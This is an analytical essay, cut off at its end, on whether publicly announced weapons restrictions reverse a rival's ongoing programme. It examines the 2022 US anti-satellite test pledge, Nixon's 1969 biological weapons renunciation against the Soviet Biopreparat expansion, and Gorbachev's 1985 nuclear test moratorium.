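# Can announced restrictions reverse a rival's running weapons programme?

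## What counts as a reversal and how to tell cause from timing

An announced restriction is a public statement by a state or company that it will limit its own weapons or technology, or a rival's access to them. Examples include Richard Nixon's 1969 renunciation of American biological weapons, Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 halt to Soviet nuclear tests, American export controls on advanced computer chips, and the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026. Those who announce restrictions have many purposes, some purely domestic, but they often hope that a rival already building the weapon or technology will stop.

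Rivals sometimes stop a weapons programme soon after a state announces restrictions, and that state then takes the credit. The timing is weak evidence that the announcement caused the stop, because programmes also end when the money runs out, the weapon disappoints, or a new government has other priorities.

Restrictions can take the form of self-restraint or denial. In self-restraint, the announcer limits its own activity, for example through a renunciation, a pause or a moratorium (a declared suspension that it can end at will). Denial cuts the rival off from goods, technology, money or services, usually through sanctions or export controls. Self-restraint has to change the rival's mind, while denial can in principle stop a rival that still wants to continue.

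Writers on arms control have mostly studied self-restraint by governments. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bidgood and Revill (2026) define unilateral initiatives as measures that one state or a group of states takes to reduce or eliminate arsenals "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". That definition excludes companies and export controls, so a wider term is useful.

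A running programme is a weapons or capability effort that already has staff, money and an approved goal when the restriction is announced. Persuading a government not to start one is a different and probably easier job, because there are no laboratories to close and no generals whose careers depend on the result. Evidence that announcements discourage governments from starting programmes is therefore only weak evidence that they can stop one already under way.

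### A scale of outcomes

Reversal here means that the rival dismantles the programme or gives up its goal. Most of what governments advertise as success does not meet this standard.

| Outcome | What the rival does after the announcement |
|---|---|
| Expansion | Adds staff, money or goals, or brings the target date forward |
| Concealment | Professes to stop, or never admits to having started, and continues in secret |
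| No change | Carries on as planned |
| Slowing | Keeps the goal but reaches it later |
| Suspension | Stops work but keeps the people, plant and knowledge to resume |
| Reversal | Dismantles the programme or abandons the goal |

Concealment is hard to place on this scale, because a hidden programme may be growing or shrinking. An apparent reversal can also be exposed as concealment twenty years later, when a defector talks or an archive opens, so any verdict on a secretive state is provisional.

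Redirecting a weapons programme does not reverse it. If a government drops one missile and moves the engineers to another with the same purpose, it has ended a project but kept its goal, even if photographs show that the first missiles were scrapped.

India and Pakistan have both kept to unilateral moratoriums on nuclear testing since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty. Rabia Akhtar, in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, points out that this restraint has coexisted with rapid nuclear and conventional modernisation. Whether their record shows a suspension or an expansion depends on whether one counts test explosions or weapons. The scale applies to the programme as a whole, and a halt to a single activity within it should be reported separately.

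### How an announcement could move a rival, or provoke one

The oldest argument for self-restraint is that it reassures the rival. If each side builds because it fears what the other is building, a believable halt by one gives the other less reason to continue. The American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this argument into a procedure in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side has agreed, and invites a matching step. No concession may be large enough to endanger the side that makes it. If the rival reciprocates, meaning that it adopts a matching restriction in response, the next step can be bolder. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly and in proportion, and later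 tries again.

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz set out five conditions for strategies of this type in his 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives*. The initiator should explain its plans clearly to the enemy, and it should not raise military spending on the assumption that the enemy is about to attack. Its steps should be limited enough for the other side to match, and it should publicise them in advance, in the enemy's own country if possible. The fifth condition, a severe one, is that a step counts as sincere only if no demand for reciprocal action comes before or after it. Heinrich's *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism* quotes Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, on a more conditional kind of restraint, which one side expresses through its own actions and maintains only as long as the other side matches it.

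Admirers of GRIT sometimes expect more from it than Osgood did. He expected small steps to prompt small steps in return, with large reductions coming, if at all, at the end of a long exchange. A single dramatic renunciation is therefore a poor test of his theory, whether or not it stops a rival's programme.

Horowitz himself had doubts about the strategy. Its advocates assumed that the Soviet Union would be willing and able to follow because they believed the two countries' economies and societies were converging, but he thought they greatly exaggerated the harmony between the two. He argued that years of Cold War had turned irrational fears into settled national positions. He also worried that workers in arms factories had little reason to welcome the end of the arms race, since their wages depended on it. He was thinking of American workers, but the point applies to any running programme,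 because it employs people whose wages depend on it.

Reassurance also requires the rival to believe it, and an insincere government can issue the same press release as a sincere one. Costly signals are more convincing evidence of intent because an insincere government would lose too much by imitating them. The political scientist James Fearon's 1997 article "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" distinguishes two kinds. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as burning a stockpile and demolishing the factory, which can't be recovered whatever happens next. Or he can tie his hands by creating a penalty that he faces only if he later breaks his word. For instance, he could swear before parliament never to rebuild the factory, knowing that voters dislike being made to look foolish and would hold it against him if he did.

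Fearon was writing about threats to fight, and his idea of tying hands applies only loosely to promises of restraint. Voters may well punish a president who threatens war and then backs down, but it is much less clear that they would punish one who resumed weapons work because the enemy had never stopped. If they would not, a government that declares a moratorium its rival doesn't match is only weakly bound by it, and the rival can see this.

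How much a country gives up by announcing a restriction depends on what it would otherwise have done. In February 2019 Russia proposed not to deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and it dropped the commitment in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in the same volume as Akhtar, thinks this slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he concedes that the absence of Russian deployments may reflect a lack of industrial capacity. If so, Russia gave up nothing by making the commitment. Some American officials similarly suspected that the Soviet test moratorium of 1985 was an empty gesture, because they believed Moscow had already completed its round of tests. Bidgood and Revill therefore advise governments that want reciprocation to choose steps that require a real sacrifice and are hard to undo.

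Denying a programme the imported parts it depends on will slow it down, whatever its directors think of the sender's motives. The effect lasts until they find another supplier, smuggle the parts in, or learn to make them.

Either kind of restriction can also work through pressure within the rival government. Officials who would rather spend the money elsewhere may use a foreign announcement to argue that the threat that justified the programme has shrunk, or that the sanctions now cost more than the weapon is worth. This can only happen if such officials exist and someone listens to them.

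Renunciation and denial can also spur a rival's programme. A rival that disbelieves a renunciation may conclude that the real programme continues in secret and redouble its own. Bidgood and Revill note that governments have often dismissed such proposals as propaganda. A rival that does believe the renunciation may be more dangerous still, since it now sees a chance to take the lead while the other side has stopped. An embargo shows that foreigners can cut off the supply at will, which gives strong support to any ministry already arguing for a domestic industry. The long-run result may be a larger programme that no later embargo can affect.

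### Separating cause from timing

The claim that an announcement caused a reversal depends on what the rival would have done without the announcement. Nobody can observe that, but we can ask questions whose answers would be different if the claim were false. Five such questions apply to almost any case.

1. Did the rival's leaders know of the announcement, and did they believe it?
2. Does the decision date fall after the announcement? The decision date is the day on which the leaders chose their course, and it may precede the visible result by years.
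3. Was the programme already failing, or already finished?
4. Is there a common cause, an event that moved both the announcer and the rival, so that one seems to follow the other?
5. Do records of the decision mention the announcement?

A claim that an announced restriction reversed a weapons programme most often fails because the programme carried on. If the programme did stop, the announcement cannot have caused the decision if the leaders made it before they had any inkling of the announcement. They may have learned of it before the speech if diplomats briefed them privately. A pledge of self-restraint likewise cannot reassure a government that has never heard of it. Restrictions that deny supplies, however, can work without the rival knowing about them, because an engineer can run out of parts without knowing why.

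Other answers only weaken the claim that the announcement caused the reversal. If the rival government didn't believe the announcement, reassurance is a less plausible explanation, but the announcement could still have influenced that government through its own public. A failing programme might have continued for another decade, and the announcement might have ended it sooner by giving the government a way to stop without embarrassment. If both sides' decisions had a common cause, the announcement deserves less of the credit, and sometimes none. For example, if a thaw in relations led one side to renounce a weapon and the other to abandon it, the renunciation may have been a result of the thaw and not a cause of the reversal.

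Records need the most careful handling. If the archives are closed, the lack of any recorded mention of the announcement means little. If full minutes are available and nobody in them brings it up, that counts heavily against the claim that the announcement caused the reversal. A mention doesn't prove the claim either, because leaders explain their decisions to suit an audience and may credit a neighbour's example when they had in fact run out of money. The best evidence is a private statement, made at the time, that doesn't flatter the speaker. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses the term "hoop test" for a test that a claim must pass to survive, and "smoking gun" for evidence that nearly establishes the claim by itself. The decision date is a hoop test. A minute in which a leader says he is stopping because of the announcement would be a smoking gun, but few such minutes exist.

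The opposite mistake is to overlook an effect that the announcement did have. A programme that continued at its old pace might have expanded without the announcement. This can always be claimed, so there is reason to ask for evidence, such as an expansion plan that the rival shelved.

Announcements of self-restraint are also subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we can observe differ systematically from those we cannot. Lists of sanctions imposed, for example, omit the governments that gave in to the threat alone. Heinrich cites the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control is unrealistic when it is most necessary and unnecessary when it is realistic. Bidgood and Revill, comparing three Cold War initiatives, suggest that announcing restraint may be more viable once weapons development or production has levelled off. If both claims are right, the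 announcements that seem to work will cluster in the years when the rival had least reason to keep building.

### The 2022 anti-satellite pledge, with numbers

A recent American pledge is a good case to work through because the relevant events are few, dated and hard to hide. On 18 April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles launch from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and release a vehicle that hits a satellite at very high speed. The collision creates debris, some of which can stay in orbit for decades.

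Two rivals had running programmes. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at an altitude of 865 kilometres on 11 January 2007, leaving 3,536 trackable pieces of debris, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). On 15 November 2021, a Russian Nudol interceptor struck the defunct Soviet satellite Cosmos 1408 at about 480 kilometres (Panda, *The Dangerous Fallout of Russia's Anti-Satellite Missile Test*, 2021). The United States made its pledge five months later.

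The pledge required little of the United States, which gave up no missiles and demolished no launchers. The Secure World Foundation, a space sustainability group that had long campaigned for such a commitment, welcomed it in a statement carried by SpaceNews (2022) and said the pledge made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, praised it as a way to promote norms of responsible behaviour. American officials described it in similar terms and did not present it as a means of disarming anyone. Still, a norm against destructive tests would need to extend to the other states that conduct them.

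China responded the next day. According to SpaceNews, foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said the United States had been the first country to test anti-satellite missiles, in 1959, and had tested them more than any other. Russia's first response was politer. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov called the pledge a step in the right direction, but in remarks quoted in The EurAsian Times' *‘Stop The Hypocritical Practice’*, he asked whether Washington would now reconsider Russia's moratorium on medium-range missiles, noted that the Americans had already finished their own anti-satellite tests, and recalled a Russian and Chinese proposal for a treaty against placing weapons in space.

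The United States then took the moratorium to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41 in support of it on 7 December 2022, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India, the only other country to have destroyed a satellite this way, abstained. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, collected the official statements and interviewed diplomats and experts about them. China complained that the pledge was too narrow and suggested that the United States was seeking advantage under the guise of arms control. Russia called the pledge purely declarative, and later a ploy to deny a "shield" to states that lacked the weapon. Both countries joined a statement in October 2022 that described such commitments as a step in the right direction but insufficient. They said they preferred a binding treaty, though France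 pointed out that the existing draft did not cover weapons fired from the ground.

Since the pledge, neither state is known to have carried out a destructive direct-ascent test. CSIS's *2025 Space Threat Assessment* (2025) found no known test or use of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles by any nation since its previous edition. In two fact sheets from June 2026, *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) lists only the 2021 strike as destructive, and *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) describes China's later tests as non-destructive. For the second half of 2026, the only evidence is the absence of any report. That is decent evidence, because a test that scattered thousands of fragments in orbit would be difficult to hide.

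China did test a weapon in space in late October 2026. A satellite named Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile that China had launched from Earth, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The interceptor started in orbit, so it was not a direct-ascent weapon, and its target was not a satellite. 1news.az's *China tested a weapon to destroy satellites in Earth orbit*, which relays an earlier Reuters story, adds that the test left no dangerous accumulation of debris. The test therefore falls outside the pledge's category, and the count stays at zero.

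So there were two destructive tests before the pledge and none after it. How impressed should anyone be?

There were two tests in the 15.3 years from January 2007 to the pledge, or about 0.13 a year. If tests arrive at random at that steady average rate and the pledge had no effect, the probability of seeing none in t years is e^(−0.13t). About 0.6 tests would be expected in the 4.6 years from April 2022 to December 2026, so **even if the pledge did nothing, the chance of the test-free period since April 2022 would be about 55%** (e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55). For that chance to fall below 5%, the conventional threshold for surprise, the period without tests would have to last about 23 years, or until 2045.

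The same figure also sets an upper limit on how strongly the silence supports the view that the pledge worked. A perfect deterrent would have made silence certain, so the evidence favours perfect deterrence over no effect by 1 to 0.55, or a factor of 1.8. Someone who considered only those two possibilities and initially gave deterrence a one in five chance should now give it a little under one in three.

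Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.016 to 0.47 a year. Starting the period on the day of a test also inflates the rate, since there was only one test in the 15.3 years after that day. The end point isn't neutral either. Governments tend to announce restrictions when a rival has just done something alarming, and a quiet spell after such an event would be likely anyway.

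| Assumption | Tests a year | Chance of silence to December 2026 with no effect | Silence needed to fall below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests in 15.3 years | 0.13 | 55% | 23 years |
| One test in 15.3 years | 0.07 | 74% | 46 years |
| Lowest rate in the interval | 0.016 | 93% | 189 years |
| Highest rate in the interval | 0.47 | 11% | 6 years |

Even at the highest of these rates, the lack of destructive tests since the pledge is not yet surprising. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because the two tests came from different countries and each country may have needed only one. China had already gone more than fifteen years without destroying a satellite when the pledge was announced in 2022, so the pledge cannot have caused it to stop.

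China's count is larger if it includes suspected tests that destroyed no satellite. Secure World Foundation's chronology lists eleven known or suspected direct-ascent tests from July 2005 up to the pledge, or about 0.65 a year. At that rate, one would expect 1.7 more between the pledge and December 2024, when the chronology ends. It lists two, in June 2022 and April 2023. Many of the entries are uncertain, because China describes such launches as missile defence tests and the two technologies are very similar, but the series as it stands shows no sign of slowing.

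The five questions lead to much the same conclusion. Both governments clearly knew of the pledge, and neither trusted it. The Russia expert whom Sooi interviewed described a standing concern that it was a "cunning plan" to strip Russia of a capability that America would keep, and asked how anyone would distinguish an anti-satellite test from a missile defence test. No decision to stop by either government has come to light, so there is no decision date or record to check.

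China and Russia, meanwhile, had already proved all that a destructive test can. American intelligence judged in April 2021 that China had fielded ground-based missiles for use against satellites in low orbit. Russia had tested Nudol around ten times, by The Space Review's count, and carried out its destructive test in November 2021. Debris is also an obvious common cause, because it threatens the satellites of whichever state creates it, and there are far more satellites to hit than in 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* makes the related case, summed up in its title, that such tests are worth little to the states that conduct them. A government that had reached this conclusion on its own would behave as Russia and China have.

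The pledge may still have made another destructive test somewhat less likely, but it did not reverse the programmes, which are still running. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) examines reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes Russian investment in nuclear-armed satellites, which would threaten low orbit in another way. On the scale of outcomes, China's direct-ascent programme counts as no change, or arguably as expansion if the new interceptor is real. Russia's is harder to place on the public evidence, but nothing suggests a reversal.

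The pledge did have a demonstrable effect on other countries. By October 2023, 37 states had made the same commitment, and Japan's government explicitly attributed its own to deliberations that followed the American announcement. This is the kind of evidence needed to answer the fifth question, and it supports a causal claim about diplomacy. But the United States was the only one of the 37 that had ever shot down a satellite with such a missile. The Philippine representative whom Sooi interviewed said that his country was considering a moratorium, that it had no such weapons, and that the states that had them should declare one.

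## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease-causing organisms such as anthrax bacteria. He renounced both lethal and incapacitating kinds, without asking other countries to do so first. He let American scientists keep working on defences such as vaccines, and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks of the weapons. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce.

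In 1969 Nixon gave up a weapon that the United States had spent 25 years developing, just when the work had begun to succeed, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The anti-satellite pledge of 2022, by contrast, did not remove any American missiles. Nixon kept chemical weapons, promising only that the United States would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. He also endorsed a British draft treaty against biological weapons and said he hoped other nations would follow.

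Nixon's advisers did not think he was giving up much. The President's Science Advisory Committee had concluded that biological weapons acted slowly, behaved unpredictably and kept badly in storage, so they had little use on a battlefield and limited value as a deterrent. The National Security Council reached much the same view at a meeting a week before Nixon's speech. Officials also worried that others might acquire such weapons. The CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries faced few obstacles to getting some biological or chemical capability. The United States already had a huge nuclear arsenal, so it had little to gain from a cheap weapon of mass destruction and a good deal to fear from others having one.

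The Vietnam War added urgency, because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there and Soviet diplomats were calling this a crime against humanity. Bidgood and Revill also describe a petition in which 5,000 scientists demanded an end to the herbicides and a review of the whole policy. Renouncing biological weapons relieved some of the pressure while allowing the United States to keep both tear gas and herbicides.

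Nixon does not seem to have aimed to reverse a Soviet programme. American intelligence knew little about it, and his diplomats apparently didn't discuss the renunciation with their Soviet counterparts beforehand. But the United States carried out the renunciation thoroughly and publicly. It began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971, and American and foreign reporters watched the disposal. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that his visit had been superficial. The renunciation was a costly signal, though the United States gave up less than it appeared to if Nixon's advisers were right that the weapons had little military value.

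### The Soviet programme before 1969

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that no other country had such a programme at the time, and that neither Germany nor the United States was yet an enemy. After 1945 Soviet scientists learned much from captured Japanese staff and published American work. They eventually made weapons out of nine agents, including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tested them in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea.

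Zilinskas (2016) gives the fullest account of what happened next in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. On 17 August 1967 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a top secret decree calling for Soviet preparations corresponding to what they took to be an extensive and successful American programme of chemical and biological warfare. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst whom Zilinskas quotes, could not obtain the decree from the Russian archives, but he found a reference to it in the index to files that are still closed.

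Not much seems to have come of the preparations. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later programme, recalled that the work of the late 1960s was unfocused, and so unproductive that the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Soviet biology was also in a very poor state. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics, and his influence outlasted Khrushchev's fall in 1964. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

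Zilinskas treats the decree as support for Domaradskij's recollection. This is odd, because leaders who order more preparations have evidently not lost interest. Perhaps the order had little effect. The evidence is thin on both points, since the recollection is one participant's memory and no outside historian has been able to obtain the decree.

If Domaradskij was right, Nixon's announcement came at a very good time, because the Soviet programme had produced little for its money and some Soviet officials wanted to end it. Zilinskas thinks the American statement that such weapons were of no use may have strengthened the sceptics in the Soviet defence ministry. If the sceptics had won, people would surely have credited Nixon with ending a programme that was already failing before he spoke.

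### The decision to expand

The sceptics lost, and two men seem to have been mainly responsible. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist still in his thirties who had good contacts in the West and even better ones in the Communist Party. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970 and soon afterwards one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. Western biologists were learning to isolate genes and would soon be able to transfer them between organisms, now called genetic engineering. Ovchinnikov probably feared that Soviet biology, already far behind, would never catch up.

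In 1970 or early 1971, he reportedly wrote a memorandum to the Central Committee on the need to use the new biology for weapons. He modelled it on a 1938 memorandum in which a physicist had urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons, and he wanted the same kind of long commitment and lavish funding.

Yefim Smirnov, a colonel-general and military doctor, had run the General Staff's biological weapons directorate since the 1950s. He already believed the weapons were worth having, but he needed an answer to colleagues who said that the programme solved no problems. Ovchinnikov could argue that genetic engineering might produce plague bacteria that resisted antibiotics, or a smallpox virus deadlier than the natural one, and that the Americans might get there first. Smirnov's support was essential because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left them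 to the defence ministry. Even a scientist who charmed Brezhnev had to get the project past the General Staff.

In 1971 a top secret edict gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that answered to the military. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the very end of that year. A new 15th Directorate replaced Smirnov's old directorate, and Smirnov ran the new one until 1985.

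The date of the decision is somewhat uncertain. Zilinskas gives a range of 1969 to 1971, and a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute has dated the first of three governing decrees to 1973. But if the memorandum did prompt the decision, Soviet leaders chose to expand their programme after Nixon's speech.

The Soviet biological weapons programme became the largest any country has ever had. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making agents if war with the United States seemed near, and together they could have made thousands of tons within a year. In *Biohazard*, his memoir of helping to run Biopreparat, Ken Alibek describes a twenty-year expansion from 1972 and a stockpile of hundreds of tons.

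American openness may even have helped the Soviet programme. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled a design that the United States had declassified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book. But the new science achieved less than its promoters had promised. In 1990 the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains, and the Soviet military could not deliver them to the United States beyond Alaska.

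### Exposure and official end

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and caused an epidemic downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects government documents, notes that the outbreak raised Western suspicions, but the true cause stayed hidden. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989.

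The British and American governments asked Mikhail Gorbachev to shut the programme down in March 1990, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further approaches by July 1991. None succeeded, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew of it. By contrast, in October 1991 he matched American withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons within days.

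In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered its end, but his own military undermined him. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to the military sites in the Trilateral Statement, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks broke down in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin the government again denied that an offensive programme had ever existed. The defence ministry's three laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, so nobody outside Russia could say whether all the work had stopped.

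It took a defection and the collapse of the Soviet Union to bring the Soviet programme to an official end, more than 22 years after Nixon's speech. On the scale of outcomes, the years after 1969 count as both expansion and concealment.

### Three explanations

There is little direct evidence of why the US renunciation failed to stop the Soviet programme. The Soviet documents from the time of the decision are secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken publicly only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Most of what historians know comes from interviews conducted decades later with Biopreparat scientists, who lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top. The dates are better established than the motives, and it helps to compare the public events with the secret ones.

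| Date | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | American agencies go on to send false reports that the work continues |
| 1970 to early 1971 | American diplomats notice a softer Soviet line on a treaty | Ovchinnikov reportedly writes his memorandum |
| Mid-1971 | Destruction of American stocks begins | The United States stops the false reports |
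| End of 1971 | Treaty talks are well advanced | The Central Committee approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | The Soviet Union signs the treaty | The expansion goes ahead |
| August 1972 | Petrovsky visits the former American laboratories | |

The Soviet leaders may not have believed Nixon. Sergei Rogov, who headed Russia's institute for US and Canadian studies, later told interviewers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB told them that the United States still had a biological weapons programme and that the Soviet Union had to have one too.

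The timing also makes the Soviet disbelief easier to understand. When Ovchinnikov wrote his memorandum, the Americans had not yet begun the widely publicised destruction of their weapons. When the Central Committee approved the expansion, the destruction had been under way for less than six months, and Petrovsky's tour was still eight months off. The Soviet leaders were judging a speech and the first few months of evidence. Faster destruction might have been more convincing, though not if Rogov was right.

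We know from the briefings only what junior people heard, which weakens this explanation. Zilinskas infers that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their own sources that the American programme was over. Soviet intelligence apparently never found a secret American programme, and none existed. Senior officials may have professed disbelief because it was convenient, even if their juniors were sincere.

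A second possibility is that the United States led Soviet leaders to disbelieve the renunciation. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. This contradicted the president's policy, and neither the National Security Council nor the CIA knew about it until early 1971. The false reports stopped by the middle of that year.

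Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, drew attention to this operation. He named Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans, as one of the channels, and dated an intensification of the Soviet biological effort to January 1973. Whether the decision came then or in 1971, the operation may have encouraged it, because the false reports were arriving while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. A general may well give more weight to a secret report from a trusted agent than to a presidential speech.

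But nobody has found any sign that the Soviet leaders acted on the false American reports. Leitenberg found no reference to the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but this is weak evidence because the papers begin some fifteen years after the decision. His interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists are better evidence, and from them he concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He and Zilinskas had earlier called it "a horrendous mistake" in their joint book, and the Federation of American Scientists reports their view that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. These views are compatible, since a false report can strengthen a belief without changing what anyone does.

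Smirnov had other material to draw on, including a lead article that a journal of the US Army's staff college ran in 1970 on "ethnic weapons", which would exploit inherited differences between populations. In the Soviet Union an article like that would have signalled official approval, and Zilinskas supposes that Smirnov read it that way. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American capabilities, so the generals would probably have heard about an American threat without the FBI's help.

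The remaining explanation is that Ovchinnikov wanted money to rebuild Soviet biology, and the surest way to get it was to offer the military a weapon. People credit him with saying, perhaps apocryphally, that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several of the scientists interviewed thought he had no personal interest in biological weapons, and nearly all of them regarded him as the man who had won over the leadership. The later director of his institute also said he had persuaded the leadership, in an admiring interview that called the work "biosecurity". Civilian science did receive some of the funding, and a 1974 decree set out to develop biotechnology for medicine, agriculture and industry.

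This explanation fits the dates best. It explains why a programme that had been close to cancellation suddenly grew, and why it grew just as genetic engineering was becoming possible. The experiments that founded the field took place in 1972 and 1973, so Ovchinnikov was promoting what it might achieve. The explanation also works whether or not Soviet leaders believed Nixon.

Its evidence is nonetheless weaker than it sounds. Pasechnik, the source for the memorandum, never read it himself and learned what it contained from friends at the Academy of Sciences. The witnesses were also mostly scientists, who would naturally remember a story in which a scientist was decisive. The General Staff's version might give Smirnov the larger role, but no one has heard it. American researchers interviewed Soviet military planners in the early 1990s, and the two volumes of results do not contain the word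 "biological".

The most likely account combines the first and third explanations. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted the programme for their own reasons, and suspicion of the Americans gave them an argument that was hard to refute. The deception may have made that argument slightly more persuasive.

Even if Soviet leaders had trusted Nixon completely, they might have kept their programme, because the military had uses for biological weapons that did not depend on the Americans having any. Many of the scientists said that the target was China, with which the Soviet Union had fought a border conflict in 1969. Another idea, which Zilinskas pieces together from interviews, was to infect the survivors of a nuclear war to slow the United States' recovery. If anything, the American renunciation would have made a surprise attack easier, though there is no evidence that anyone in Moscow made that argument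 at the time.

### The treaty the Soviet Union signed and broke

The announcement had more effect on Soviet diplomats. Britain wanted a treaty on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union insisted on one that also covered chemical weapons. In August 1970 American officials reported signs that the Soviet position was about to change. By the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union had submitted its own draft for a separate ban, and on 5 August it and the United States submitted identical texts. These became the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Both countries signed it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

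Nixon's announcement probably helped bring about the Soviet shift in the talks. It gave the British approach American support and left the United States with no arsenal to protect in the negotiations. Bidgood and Revill say only that the situation it created "appears to have facilitated" the shift. Other factors also contributed, including the quarrel with China, the expense of the arms race and both sides' wish for an agreement on nuclear missiles, which mattered far more to them. The evidence for the shift also consists largely of American officials' reports of what Soviet diplomats were doing, which don't establish why they were doing it. Even so, the case that the announcement influenced the Soviet position in the talks is much stronger than the case that it influenced the weapons programme, which changed in the opposite direction.

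The Soviet Union risked very little by signing the treaty. According to Leitenberg, the superpowers' text left out two provisions of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. Without inspectors, the main danger was that someone would reveal the programme. The Soviet authorities classified it more highly than their nuclear weapons and told very few people about it, so most of the officials who dealt with the treaty may well not have known that their government was about to break it. Biopreparat could easily disguise its weapons work as civilian production, because a factory that grows bacteria for medicines looks much like one that grows them for bombs.

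Brezhnev seems to have seen no contradiction between the treaty and Biopreparat. Zilinskas quotes him telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to obtain their credits and technology, and that the massive military programmes would continue. Once the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, however, it could no longer use its biological weapons as a deterrent, because that would have meant admitting that it had them.

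## The Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and continued American testing

In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while the United States continued. On 29 July Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader for less than five months, announced that his country would carry out no nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until 1 January 1986. The halt would last longer if the United States also stopped testing. Both countries had tested only underground since agreeing in 1963 to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

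In January 1986 Gorbachev extended the moratorium as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. In March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*, he promised to hold off until the next American explosion. American testing continued, but he extended the halt again in May, in a speech about the Chernobyl accident, and in August he extended it to the end of the year. He ended it only when the United States tested in February 1987.

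The United States conducted more than 20 tests during the 19 months of the Soviet halt. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the fullest critical account of the testing dispute, counts 62 American tests from 1984 to 1987, an average of about 25 every 19 months. The Soviet halt therefore did not noticeably slow American testing, so it rates as "no change" on the scale of outcomes.

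### Why the United States refused

This case is easier to judge than the biological one because many of the papers in which Ronald Reagan's officials discussed their response to the Soviet halt are now public.

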